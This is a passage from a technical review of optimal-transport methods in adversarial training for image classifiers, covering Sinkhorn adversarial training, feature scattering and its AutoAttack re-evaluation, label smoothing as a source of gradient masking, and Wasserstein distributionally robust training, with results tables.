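On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the terms lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Song and colleagues had reported that adding all three terms to PGD training raised it by 7.2 points at a budget of 4/255. The smaller budget doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because with a training budget of 4/255, ATDA's average accuracy under the trust-region attack was still two points below that of mixed training. On CIFAR-100, the terms raised accuracy slightly under PGD and by two to five points under the trust-region attack, so matching means and covariances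 may have some value there.

### The entropy weight

Bouniot and colleagues also varied the entropy weight. The next table gives average accuracy under PGD up to 16/255.

| Entropy weight | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.44% | 4.16% |
| 0.1 | 39.94% | 5.18% |
| 1 | 44.26% | 29.69% |
| 10 | 44.69% | 28.55% |
| 100 | 44.38% | 27.59% |
| Min-max training | 44.18% | 27.27% |

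At a weight of 100, the method was barely better than min-max training on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. If the squared distances between logits are well below 100, the divergence at that weight measures little more than the gap between the means, so matching means alone seems to add almost nothing. Lowering the weight from 100 to 1 gained two points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, the weight of 1 did better than a weight of 100 at a budget of 8/255 (28.77% against 24.02%) but worse at 2/255 (42.46% against 47.09%).

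With small weights, networks trained on CIFAR-100 did worse than one with no protection, even though their loss still included min-max training's classification term. The cause is unclear. The Sinkhorn iteration converges more slowly as the weight shrinks, so 50 passes may have left the plans far from optimal. The plans themselves may also be a problem, because each CIFAR-100 batch has only about one image per class. If a nearly one-to-one plan doesn't match an attacked image with its original, it usually matches it with an image of another class. An experiment with more iterations would help distinguish these explanations.

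### Longer training and weak attacks

The WideResNet needed 400 epochs with the Sinkhorn divergence, while the other methods converged in 200. The 50 iterations per batch take little compute, but doubling the number of epochs roughly doubles the total training compute, including the attacks. The extra epochs and a different learning-rate schedule could also account for some of the three-point difference.

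The attacks were also weak. PGD ran for only ten steps, which is few, especially at budgets of up to 30/255. The trust-region attack ran for 2,000 iterations but was less effective than PGD on CIFAR-10. For example, Sinkhorn adversarial training had an average accuracy of 56.29% under the trust-region attack and 51.93% under PGD, at budgets of up to 16/255. Bouniot and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and more PGD steps might not have made up for its absence. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a fast one-step method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a gap about three times as large as the lead in question.

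### Sliced transport and a test with AutoAttack

Le, Tariq and Woo (2023) ran that missing test in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory* while developing a competing method that uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which reduces transport to one dimension. The method projects the clean and adversarial logits onto random directions in logit space, 32 on CIFAR-10 and 128 on CIFAR-100. Along each direction, it sorts both sets of projections, matches them by rank and adds up the transport costs. It needs no entropy weight and no iteration.

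The matches also show which way each attacked image would have to move to reach its assigned partners. Averaging over the random directions gives a unit vector $r_i$ for image $i$, and a second penalty makes the logits less sensitive to the image along that vector:

$$\Big\lVert\frac{\partial\,(r_i\cdot z(x_i))}{\partial x_i}\Big\rVert^2$$

This is a form of Jacobian regularisation, which normally uses random vectors. Le and colleagues regard $r_i$ as the direction in which an attack moves the logits most easily. That holds only if transport matches the attacked image with its own original. In the two-image example, the attacked feature at 0.9 is matched to 1, so the vector points away from where the feature started. The difference between the image's own clean and adversarial logits would give the attack's direction without transport.

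All the CIFAR networks in the table are WideResNet-34-10s, and the Tiny ImageNet networks are PreAct ResNet-18s. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 86.54 / 45.77 | 59.77 / 23.28 | 33.81 / 8.98 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 86.63 / 46.28 | 60.61 / 24.57 | 39.69 / 6.48 |
| TRADES | 84.71 / 52.06 | 57.46 / 27.15 | 35.91 / 8.28 |
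| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 83.19 / 50.73 | 53.61 / 24.32 | did not converge |
| Sliced transport | 84.26 / 51.97 | 57.69 / 24.35 | 37.05 / 8.72 |
| Sliced transport and Jacobian penalty | 84.01 / 52.57 | 58.20 / 28.36 | 37.97 / 8.91 |

Sinkhorn adversarial training evidently does improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was only 2.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, so the transport term wasn't simply making PGD less effective. It also still led min-max training by five points when both had 100 epochs, so longer training can't explain the advantage on this dataset.

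The size of that lead is more doubtful. Le and colleagues tested every network after its last epoch, and min-max training tends to lose robust accuracy by then because the network overfits the attacked training images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports a similar 46.26% for min-max training of the same architecture, but Levi and colleagues measured 51.52%, which is higher than the Sinkhorn figure. The transport penalty may work largely by limiting late overfitting, and stopping min-max training earlier could bring much of the same benefit. Comparing both methods at their best epoch, chosen on separate validation images, would test this explanation.

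On CIFAR-100, Sinkhorn adversarial training gained one point in robust accuracy over min-max training but lost six in clean accuracy, and it took 400 epochs instead of 100. On Tiny ImageNet, it failed to converge even in 400. Le and colleagues blame the entropy term, which blurs the transport plan. They think this leaves each image without a clear direction to move in when there are many dimensions. The ablation by Bouniot and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because reducing the blur made training on CIFAR-100 much worse.

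Sliced transport avoided the convergence problem, but on its own it added only about one point to min-max training on CIFAR-100. The Jacobian penalty added another four, so most of the full method's gain in that setting came from the penalty rather than from matching distributions. Adding the full method to two stronger versions of TRADES on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 and 0.3 points, respectively, and clean accuracy by 0.4 and 1.7 points.

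### Other uses of transport

A few other defences have used transport between features. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) trains a generator network to produce varied perturbations from random numbers, without following the classifier's gradient, and adds the transport cost between clean and adversarial representations to the cross-entropy. Its robustness was comparable to that of existing methods. For text, Formento and colleagues found transport more useful as a measurement than as a training loss. When they trained with the MMD, the Wasserstein distance between clean and adversarial features fell steadily and tracked the relation between the two distributions more smoothly than the MMD did.

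More recent work tends to use transport for other purposes. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) applies it to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of written class descriptions. The method aligns image and text features at test time without retraining the network, so the network doesn't learn to keep its features stable under attack. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) apply transport to the images themselves, to measure how far an attacker has shifted the input distribution.

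## Using transport distance to create the perturbations

Sinkhorn adversarial training uses a transport distance to pull clean and adversarial features together, whereas feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang introduced two years earlier, uses one to create the perturbations. Its attack maximizes the transport distance between the clean and perturbed features of a batch, without using the labels. The network then learns to classify the perturbed images with a cross-entropy loss, which has no term comparing features.

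### Two objectives instead of one

Let $X$ be a batch of $n$ clean images, $X'$ the perturbed batch and $f_\theta$ the network's logits. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i',y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad X'=\arg\max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{OT}\big(f_\theta(X),f_\theta(X')\big)$$

In min-max training, the attack raises the classification loss and the weight updates lower it. Here the attack raises the transport distance, but the weight updates still lower the classification loss. This makes training a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains another one with its own objective. Replacing the transport distance with the sum of the classification losses would give min-max training again.

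The two objectives can have different worst-case perturbations. Suppose a batch has one image of class A with logits $(1,0)$ and one of class B with logits $(0,1)$, and the attack can rotate each logit vector by up to 90 degrees. Transport distance measures each move by the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

| Perturbed logits of A and B | Average paired cost | Transport cost | Loss per image | Answers |
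|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.31 | both wrong |
| (0, −1) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | both right |

The first row is a class swap, which is the worst case for the classification loss. Its transport distance is zero, so an attack that maximizes transport distance would not produce it. The second row has the largest transport distance possible in this example, but its classification loss is the same as on the clean images.

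Even an exact solution of the inner problem therefore does not bound the per-example robust loss. Feature scattering also gives the network a second way to lower its training loss. With an exact min-max attack, the loss can fall only if the worst perturbation does less harm. In feature scattering, it can also fall because changes in the features lead the transport attack to pick a less harmful perturbation. Each weight update treats the perturbed images as fixed, so the updates don't directly optimize for this, but the objective doesn't prevent it.

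### Why the examples in a batch are coupled

Min-max training finds each image's perturbation separately. In feature scattering, the gradient for perturbed image $j$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_{ij}\,\nabla_{x_j'}C_{ij}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the logits of clean image $i$ and perturbed image $j$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight that the transport plan puts on that pair. The attack pushes the image away from the clean images it is matched with. The plan depends on every image in the batch, so replacing one photograph can change the perturbations of all the others.

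Zhang and Wang consider this the method's main advantage, since they object that min-max training treats examples in isolation. They add that training on the perturbed images amounts to minimising the clean loss plus a regularisation term that couples the whole batch. This is true but uninformative, because one can write any loss on perturbed images as the clean loss plus a remainder. Only experiments can show whether the coupling helps.

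### The algorithm

Zhang and Wang trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a budget of 8/255. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add random noise within the budget to every image.
2. Compute the cosine distance between the logits of every clean image and every noisy one.
3. Run the Sinkhorn iteration with an entropy weight of 0.01 to get the transport plan.
4. Move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the transport cost, and clip the result to the allowed box.
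5. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, with smoothed labels.

The noise is necessary for the same reason as in TRADES, because the gradient of an image's distance from itself is zero.

The noise also makes the perturbations more varied than those of FGSM. It first shifts each pixel by an amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. After a step of $+\varepsilon$ and clipping, about half of the shifts equal $+\varepsilon$, and the rest are spread evenly between $0$ and $+\varepsilon$.

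Rescaling the logits doesn't change cosine distances, so the entropy weight keeps the same meaning throughout training. A weight of 0.01 is small enough that if one pair's cosine distance is 0.05 larger than another's, its entry in the matrix $K=e^{-C/0.01}$ is smaller by a factor of about 150. The transport plan is therefore nearly one-to-one, except among images whose logits point in almost the same direction. A good classifier gives many images of the same class such similar logits, so the plan probably spreads an image's weight over others of its class.

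Label smoothing with a factor $\alpha$ takes probability $\alpha$ from the true class in the training target and shares it equally among all $K$ classes, so the true class gets $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and every other class gets $\alpha/K$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten classes, the network learns to give the true class a probability of 0.55 and each wrong class 0.05. Zhang and Wang mention this setting only among the implementation details, but it turned out to matter a great deal for evaluation.

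### The reported results

The next table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, is PGD with the loss changed to the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 20 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 95.6 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
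| Min-max | 85.7 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 78.4 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

Feature scattering was 25.6 points more accurate than min-max training under 20-step PGD and 15.2 points more accurate under 100-step CW. It also had higher clean accuracy. Each update took less computation because its attack takes one step, while the min-max attack took seven, but it trained for 200 epochs instead of 100.

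Some of these figures look suspicious in hindsight. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to CW lowered feature scattering's accuracy by eight points but barely changed that of min-max training. On CIFAR-100, the same change lowered feature scattering's accuracy under 100 steps from 46.2% to 30.6%, while min-max training stayed at about 23%. On SVHN, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered feature scattering's accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%, and that of min-max training by 1.9 points. If accuracy depends so much on the details of the attack, a better attack may well lower it further.

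Zhang and Wang checked for gradient masking by making PGD images on other networks and using them to attack the feature-scattering network. Its accuracy was 89.0% when the images came from an undefended network and 81.6% when they came from a second network trained with feature scattering. Both accuracies are higher than under direct attack, as expected if direct attacks work properly. Zhang and Wang concluded that training had not reached a degenerate solution. The test can't support that conclusion if the attack on the second feature-scattering network was also failing.

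### The ablations

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and Wang changed only how the training perturbations were made. They tested identity matching, which pairs each image with its own perturbed version, and uniform matching, which spreads each image's weight evenly over the whole perturbed batch.

| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
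| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Attack that uses the labels | 86.9 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Identity matching | 87.4 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Uniform matching | 90.0 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Transport matching | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

Identity matching removes the coupling between images and leaves an attack on the paired distance, much like the one in TRADES. Uniform matching keeps the coupling in a very crude form. If $\hat u_i$ and $\hat v_j$ are the clean and perturbed logits scaled to length 1, the average cost over all pairs is

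$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(1-\hat u_i\cdot\hat v_j\big)=1-\bar u\cdot\bar v$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the two averages. The attack therefore pushes every image away from the same average direction. Transport matching beat both by about 13 points under 20-step PGD. The choice of solver mattered less. Replacing the Sinkhorn iteration with another approximate method changed accuracy by 0.6 points under that attack and by 3.7 under 100-step CW.

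Two other rows in the table raise doubts about the attacks, which weakens what would otherwise be good evidence for transport. A network trained on random noise, with no attack, scored 29.9% under 20-step PGD, whereas ordinary training scores zero. Training with the attack that uses the labels, apparently with a single step, led to 56.0%, 11 points more than the seven-step min-max training in the previous table. Something in the shared settings was raising accuracy under PGD, whichever perturbation the network trained on.

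### Re-evaluation with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the network that Zhang and Wang released and measured a robust accuracy of 36.64%. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, also ran AutoAttack on it and measured 36.65%. Both results are 24 points below the lowest figure in the original paper and 7.4 points below the figure for min-max training.

The table shows how each part of AutoAttack performed on this network and on some others that Croce and Hein tested. "Reported" is the accuracy each method's developers claimed.

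| Training | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
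| Sensible | 91.51 | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |

Targeted APGD exposed almost the whole gap by itself, and targeted FAB came close. APGD with cross-entropy was nearly as strong as the targeted attacks against min-max training, but 27 points weaker against feature scattering. There it also did worse than Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a sign of gradient masking, and Zhang and Wang's transfer tests could not have revealed it.

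Both the choice of loss and the targeting made the attack stronger. Under APGD with five restarts, accuracy was 62.03% with cross-entropy and 48.96% with the difference of logits ratio. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 37.29%. For min-max training, targeting changed accuracy by less than two points.

Step size also affected feature scattering and min-max training in opposite ways. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy for 100 steps. Feature scattering scored 67.38% when each step was a tenth of the budget, but 57.31% when each step was twice the budget, enough to cross the whole box. Min-max training scored 44.93% with the small steps and 46.46% with the large ones. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with such large steps works like an informed random search, and that defences against which it works best probably have a loss surface unsuited to ordinary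 gradient attacks.

### Label smoothing as a source of apparent robustness

Label smoothing can produce high accuracy under PGD without any adversarial training. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with a smoothing factor of 0.9. It classified 94.74% of clean images correctly and 74.83% under 20-step PGD, well above the min-max network they tested, which scored 51.24%. Other attacks gave a completely different result:

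| Attack | Label smoothing only | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| Targeted attack with 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images from an undefended network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The 20-step attack took smaller steps than the 10-step attack and was much weaker against the smoothed network. The last row is the clearest evidence that the smoothed network's gradients made it hard to find perturbations that were easy to find without them. The images in that row were made without any access to the smoothed network, and they fooled it almost every time.

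Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger gap between the true class's logit and the others. Smoothed labels penalise gaps beyond a certain size. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed targets, which puts every wrong logit below the true one by

$$\log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K}$$

For a smoothing factor of 0.5 and ten classes, this is $\log 11$, or about 2.4. Fu and colleagues found that logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.3 to 2.2 with a factor of 0.5. Logits this small can't make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, so the rounding problem that Croce and Hein found in some other defences is probably not the explanation here.

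Ma and colleagues propose a different explanation. The CW loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of these two terms. If one term's gradient is much larger, it determines the direction of the attack. Suppose a step to the right lowers the true logit by 2 and the wrong one by 1. This shrinks the true logit's lead, so PGD moves right. But if the true logit soon levels off on both sides while the wrong one keeps rising to the left, only a perturbation to the left can succeed. Smoothing makes this imbalance more likely because it trains all the wrong logits to be equal, which tends to flatten their gradients.

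To exploit it, Ma and colleagues spend the first 20 steps of an attack on just one of the two terms, alternating between them from one restart to the next, and the remaining 80 on the full loss. On the feature-scattering network, this reduced accuracy from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16%, without targeting particular classes. They also trained WideResNet-34-10s with and without a smoothing factor of 0.5, the same value that Zhang and Wang used:

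| Training | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Min-max | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Min-max, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing added nearly six points to min-max training under PGD and nothing under the stronger attack.

Fu and colleagues think this explanation is overstated. In their experiments, changing the attack's starting point weakened the smoothed network most, while switching the loss from cross-entropy to the CW loss hardly mattered. The small effect of the loss is little evidence against Ma and colleagues, since the imbalance they describe is inside the CW loss. The larger effect of the starting point might be stronger evidence, although starting from a different point can also move an attack away from where the gradients are imbalanced.

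### How much of the gap smoothing explains

Label smoothing is very likely part of the cause, but it doesn't seem to be enough alone. In min-max training with smoothed labels, the gap between PGD and Ma and colleagues' attack was 6.6 points, compared with 27.2 for feature scattering. Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training partly counteracts the imbalance because its perturbations push images towards particular wrong classes, which stops the wrong logits from becoming equal. The transport attack isn't designed to push images towards wrong classes and may even keep them away, as in the two-image example. Feature scattering could therefore leave the effect of smoothing mostly intact, which would explain the larger gap. However, none of these researchers tested this by training feature scattering without label smoothing.

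The related methods in the AutoAttack table fit the same pattern. Zhang also co-developed bilateral adversarial training, which came before feature scattering, and adversarial interpolation training, which followed it. Both change the labels as well as the images, and Ma and colleagues count both as using label smoothing. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 29 and 32 points lower than reported, respectively. Adversarial interpolation's reported accuracy was eight points higher than feature scattering's, but the two were level under AutoAttack.

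Sensible adversarial training lost 23 points in a different way. It stops perturbing a training image once the loss reaches a set threshold, and Ma and colleagues think training towards a fixed level of confidence causes a similar imbalance. So removing label smoothing from a method doesn't guarantee that PGD will measure its robustness correctly.

Feature scattering did produce some real robustness. A network trained with label smoothing alone had 8.15% accuracy on PGD images from an undefended network, while one trained with feature scattering had 89.0% in the same kind of test. The feature scattering network kept 36.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary training with smoothed labels fell to 0% under Ma and colleagues' attack.

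### The matching ablation after the re-evaluation

The evidence for transport matching is a comparison with identity and uniform matching that measured accuracy only under PGD and CW attacks. Croce and Hein tested only the released network, which used transport matching. The 100-step CW attack had overestimated that network's robustness by 24 points, more than twice the 10-point lead of transport over identity matching under the same attack. If the identity network's 50.6% is too high by less than 14 points, that network is more robust than the transport network.

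The transport network may well lose more accuracy than the other ablation networks under AutoAttack. Its lead over identity matching was 13 points under 20-step PGD, but smaller under 100-step CW. Between PGD and CW, the transport network lost 9.9 points, while the networks trained with uniform matching, identity matching and the attack that uses the labels lost only 5.7 to 6.9. This suggests that more of the transport network's robustness to PGD was only apparent. AutoAttack results for all the ablation networks would settle this.

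The comparison of clean accuracy is still valid, because it doesn't depend on an attack. Transport matching scored 90.0%, 2.6 points more than identity matching, but so did uniform matching, so the gain doesn't require a transport plan. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness isn't particularly good either. Levi and colleagues' DIAL, with a classification loss and a slightly larger network, had almost the same clean accuracy and was 13 points more robust under AutoAttack.

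## Distributional robustness over inputs

Papers on adversarial training also use the word "distributional" for distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network against the worst distribution of inputs within a set distance of the training data, without comparing features. Sinkhorn adversarial training makes the network reduce a transport distance, and feature scattering makes the attack increase one. In distributionally robust optimisation, the transport distance limits how far the attack can move the images themselves, and the network minimises an ordinary classification loss on the moved images. A class swap, which marginal feature matching permits, would raise this loss directly.

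### From a budget per image to a pooled budget

Let $P$ be the distribution of labelled images and $\delta$ the budget. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y)$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance each image moves under the best transport plan, then takes the $p$-th root. The distance between examples with different labels is infinite, so the attacker can only change images. $W_\infty$ replaces the average with the largest distance any image moves.

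Under $W_\infty$, the attacker can perturb each image independently by up to $\delta$, so the loss under the worst distribution is the per-example robust loss. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use this equivalence to treat min-max adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein distributional robustness.

With $W_1$ or $W_2$, only an average of the perturbation sizes has to stay within the budget, so the attacker can change images near the decision boundary slightly and exceed the budget on images further away. An average is never larger than the maximum, so every distribution allowed under $W_\infty$ is also allowed under $W_2$ and $W_1$.

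Suppose two equally weighted points lie 0.1 and 0.5 from the decision boundary, the budget is 0.3, and a point that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

| Distance | Limit | What the attacker moves to the boundary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | largest move at most 0.3 | the near point | 50% |
| $W_2$ | mean squared move at most 0.09 | the near point and 68% of the far point's weight | 84% |
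| $W_1$ | mean move at most 0.3 | both points | 100% |

Under $W_1$, moving both points uses exactly $(0.1+0.5)/2=0.3$. Under $W_2$, it would use $(0.01+0.25)/2=0.13$, which exceeds the limit of 0.09. Moving the near point uses 0.005, and the remaining 0.085 is enough to move a weight of $0.085/0.25=0.34$ from the far point, out of its total of 0.5. A single image can't be split like this, but if each point stands for thousands of images, the attacker can move 68% of those at the far point.

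Pooling also permits much larger changes to single images. With a $W_2$ budget of 8/255, an attacker who leaves 99 of every 100 images unchanged can change the remaining one by 80/255. A person would notice that change, and it might even alter what the picture shows. Low accuracy under $W_2$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network is vulnerable to hidden changes. The pooled budget makes more sense as a model of test data that differ from the training data, and Bai and colleagues also have this use in mind.

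### The penalised form

Searching over all distributions is impractical, so most methods replace the limit with a penalty. Write $c(x,x')$ for the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$ and $r$ for the limit on the average cost. With $W_2$, $c$ is the squared distance and $r=\delta^2$. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Pick any multiplier $\lambda\ge0$. If a plan keeps within the limit, then $r-\mathbb{E}\,c\ge0$, so adding $\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}\,c)$ to its loss can't lower the total.
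2. Maximise this total over all plans, including those that exceed the limit. The result is at least as high as the worst loss within the limit.
3. With no limit to share, the maximisation separates into one problem per image.

For every $\lambda$, the worst-case loss is therefore at most

$$\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big\}\Big]$$

A duality theorem adds that, under mild conditions, the lowest of these upper bounds equals the worst-case loss. In the two-point example with $W_2$, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the expression becomes

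$$0.09\lambda+\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-0.01\lambda)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-0.25\lambda)$$

It is lowest at $\lambda=4$, where it equals $0.36+0.48+0=0.84$, the same 84% as before.

In 2018, Sinha and co-authors proposed choosing $\lambda$ in advance and dropping the constant $\lambda r$. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big\}\Big]$$

An attack can approximate this one image at a time, as in min-max training, but with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. However, choosing the multiplier $\lambda$ doesn't directly set the budget. In the example, the best attack moves only the near point when $\lambda$ is slightly above 4, for an error of 50%, but moves both points when $\lambda$ is slightly below 4, for an error of 100%. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* makes the general objection that a fixed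 multiplier may suit some budget but isn't guaranteed to be close to the right one for the intended budget.

### The unified Wasserstein framework

The objective above covers PGD training but not TRADES, whose penalty compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solve this by giving the attacker two copies of each image. A data point becomes $(x,x,y)$. Moving one copy costs $c(x,x')$, and moving the other copy or changing the label costs infinity. The loss can then use both the attacked image $x'$ and the untouched $x$:

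| Method | Loss for one data point |
|---|---|
| PGD training | $L(f(x),y)+\beta\,L(f(x'),y)$ |
| TRADES | $L(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)$ |

Setting the cost to 0 for moves of up to $\varepsilon$ and to infinity for longer ones recovers the original methods. The multiplier then has no effect, and the attacker faces the usual hard limit on every image. The same construction covers a slightly altered version of MART, a relative of TRADES that gives the penalty more weight when the network assigns the true class a low probability.

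The framework leads to new methods when the transport cost rises gradually beyond $\varepsilon$ instead of jumping to infinity. An attacked image may then leave the usual box, but only if a particularly harmful perturbation lies close by. Bui and colleagues report that these softened versions are more robust than the originals, which is evidence for the softer limit. The framework also includes several older methods, but this doesn't by itself show that thinking about distributions helps, because under a hard limit each distributional version is the same as the original.

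*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) lets the attacker reweight images as well as move them, and penalizes the reweighting with a second measure of difference between distributions. If that measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each attacked image gets a weight proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$, where $L$ is its loss minus the distance penalty. With $\lambda=1$, two images with $L$ values of 0.5 and 2.5 get 12% and 88% of the weight, so training concentrates on the harder one.

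### A distribution of perturbations for each image

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) introduced adversarial distributional training, which keeps the hard limit on each image's perturbation. PGD returns one perturbation per image, while the attack in this method learns a distribution $p$ of perturbations within that limit. The aim is to stop the network from overfitting to the perturbations that one attack produces.

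If the attack only maximised the average loss over $p$, it would put all its weight on the single worst perturbation, since an average can't exceed the maximum. The method would then be min-max training again. Dong and colleagues therefore reward spread by adding the entropy $H(p)$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Delta\sim p}\,L(\theta,x+\Delta,y)+\lambda H(p)\Big]$$

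If $p$ could be any distribution over the box, the best one would be proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. Suppose the loss is 5 in one hundredth of the box and 0 everywhere else. With $\lambda=1$, the attack puts 60% of its weight on the high-loss part, and the average loss is 3. With $\lambda=0.5$, that weight rises to 99.6%. In a box with 3,072 dimensions, the high-loss part may take up a far smaller fraction, so $\lambda$ has to be small or the attack will mostly sample harmless perturbations.

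Dong and colleagues represent $p$ in three ways. The simplest draws a Gaussian vector $u$, with a learned mean and spread for every pixel value, and uses $\varepsilon\tanh(u)$ as the perturbation, which always stays inside the box. Estimating the gradient takes several random samples per step, so with $k$ samples training takes about $k$ times as long as PGD training. To avoid this, the other two each train a generator network that produces the distribution from the image. One generator outputs the mean and spread. The other also receives random numbers and turns them into perturbations, so the distribution needn't have a simple formula.

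The learned perturbations were more varied than PGD's. Over 100 test images, the average distance between perturbations of the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Dong and colleagues found the two kinds about equally harmful. They argue that training on more varied perturbations flattens the loss around each image. That seems plausible, but the training loss is an average over perturbations, so it can be low even if a few harmful ones remain.

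### Fine-tuning against a pooled attack

Bai and colleagues built an attack that uses the pooled budget. They say that even researchers who had trained networks with distributional methods had tested those networks only with ordinary attacks.

Their attack relies on an approximation for small budgets. With $W_2$ and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the worst-case loss rises by about $\delta\,\Upsilon$, where

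$$\Upsilon=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1^2}$$

and the best attack moves every pixel value of an image, in the direction of the gradient's sign, by

$$\delta\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1}{\Upsilon}$$

If two images have gradient norms of 1 and 3, $\Upsilon$ is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the images move by $0.45\delta$ and $1.34\delta$. The attack moves an image farther when its loss rises faster. Under $W_\infty$, both images would move by $\delta$, as in FGSM. Taking many small steps gives a pooled version of PGD.

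Cross-entropy is a poor loss for such an attack because it keeps rising on images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack wastes budget on them. Bai and colleagues set the difference of logits ratio to zero for those images, which leaves the whole budget for images the network still classifies correctly.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) turns the attack into a training method. It replaces the limit on each image in the TRADES objective with a $W_2$ limit on the whole training set. Because $\Upsilon$ depends on every training image and changes whenever the network does, the method estimates it from a random tenth of the data before each update. It then runs 20 steps of the pooled attack on the batch with a budget of $\delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the same quantity within the batch. The attack uses the modified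 logits ratio, while the network trains on cross-entropy.

The experiments fine-tuned five already robust networks for up to 20 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, because training from scratch would have taken a lot of compute. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after fine-tuning. The attacks used 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Original training | Clean | Limit per image ($W_\infty$) | Pooled limit ($W_2$) |
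|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
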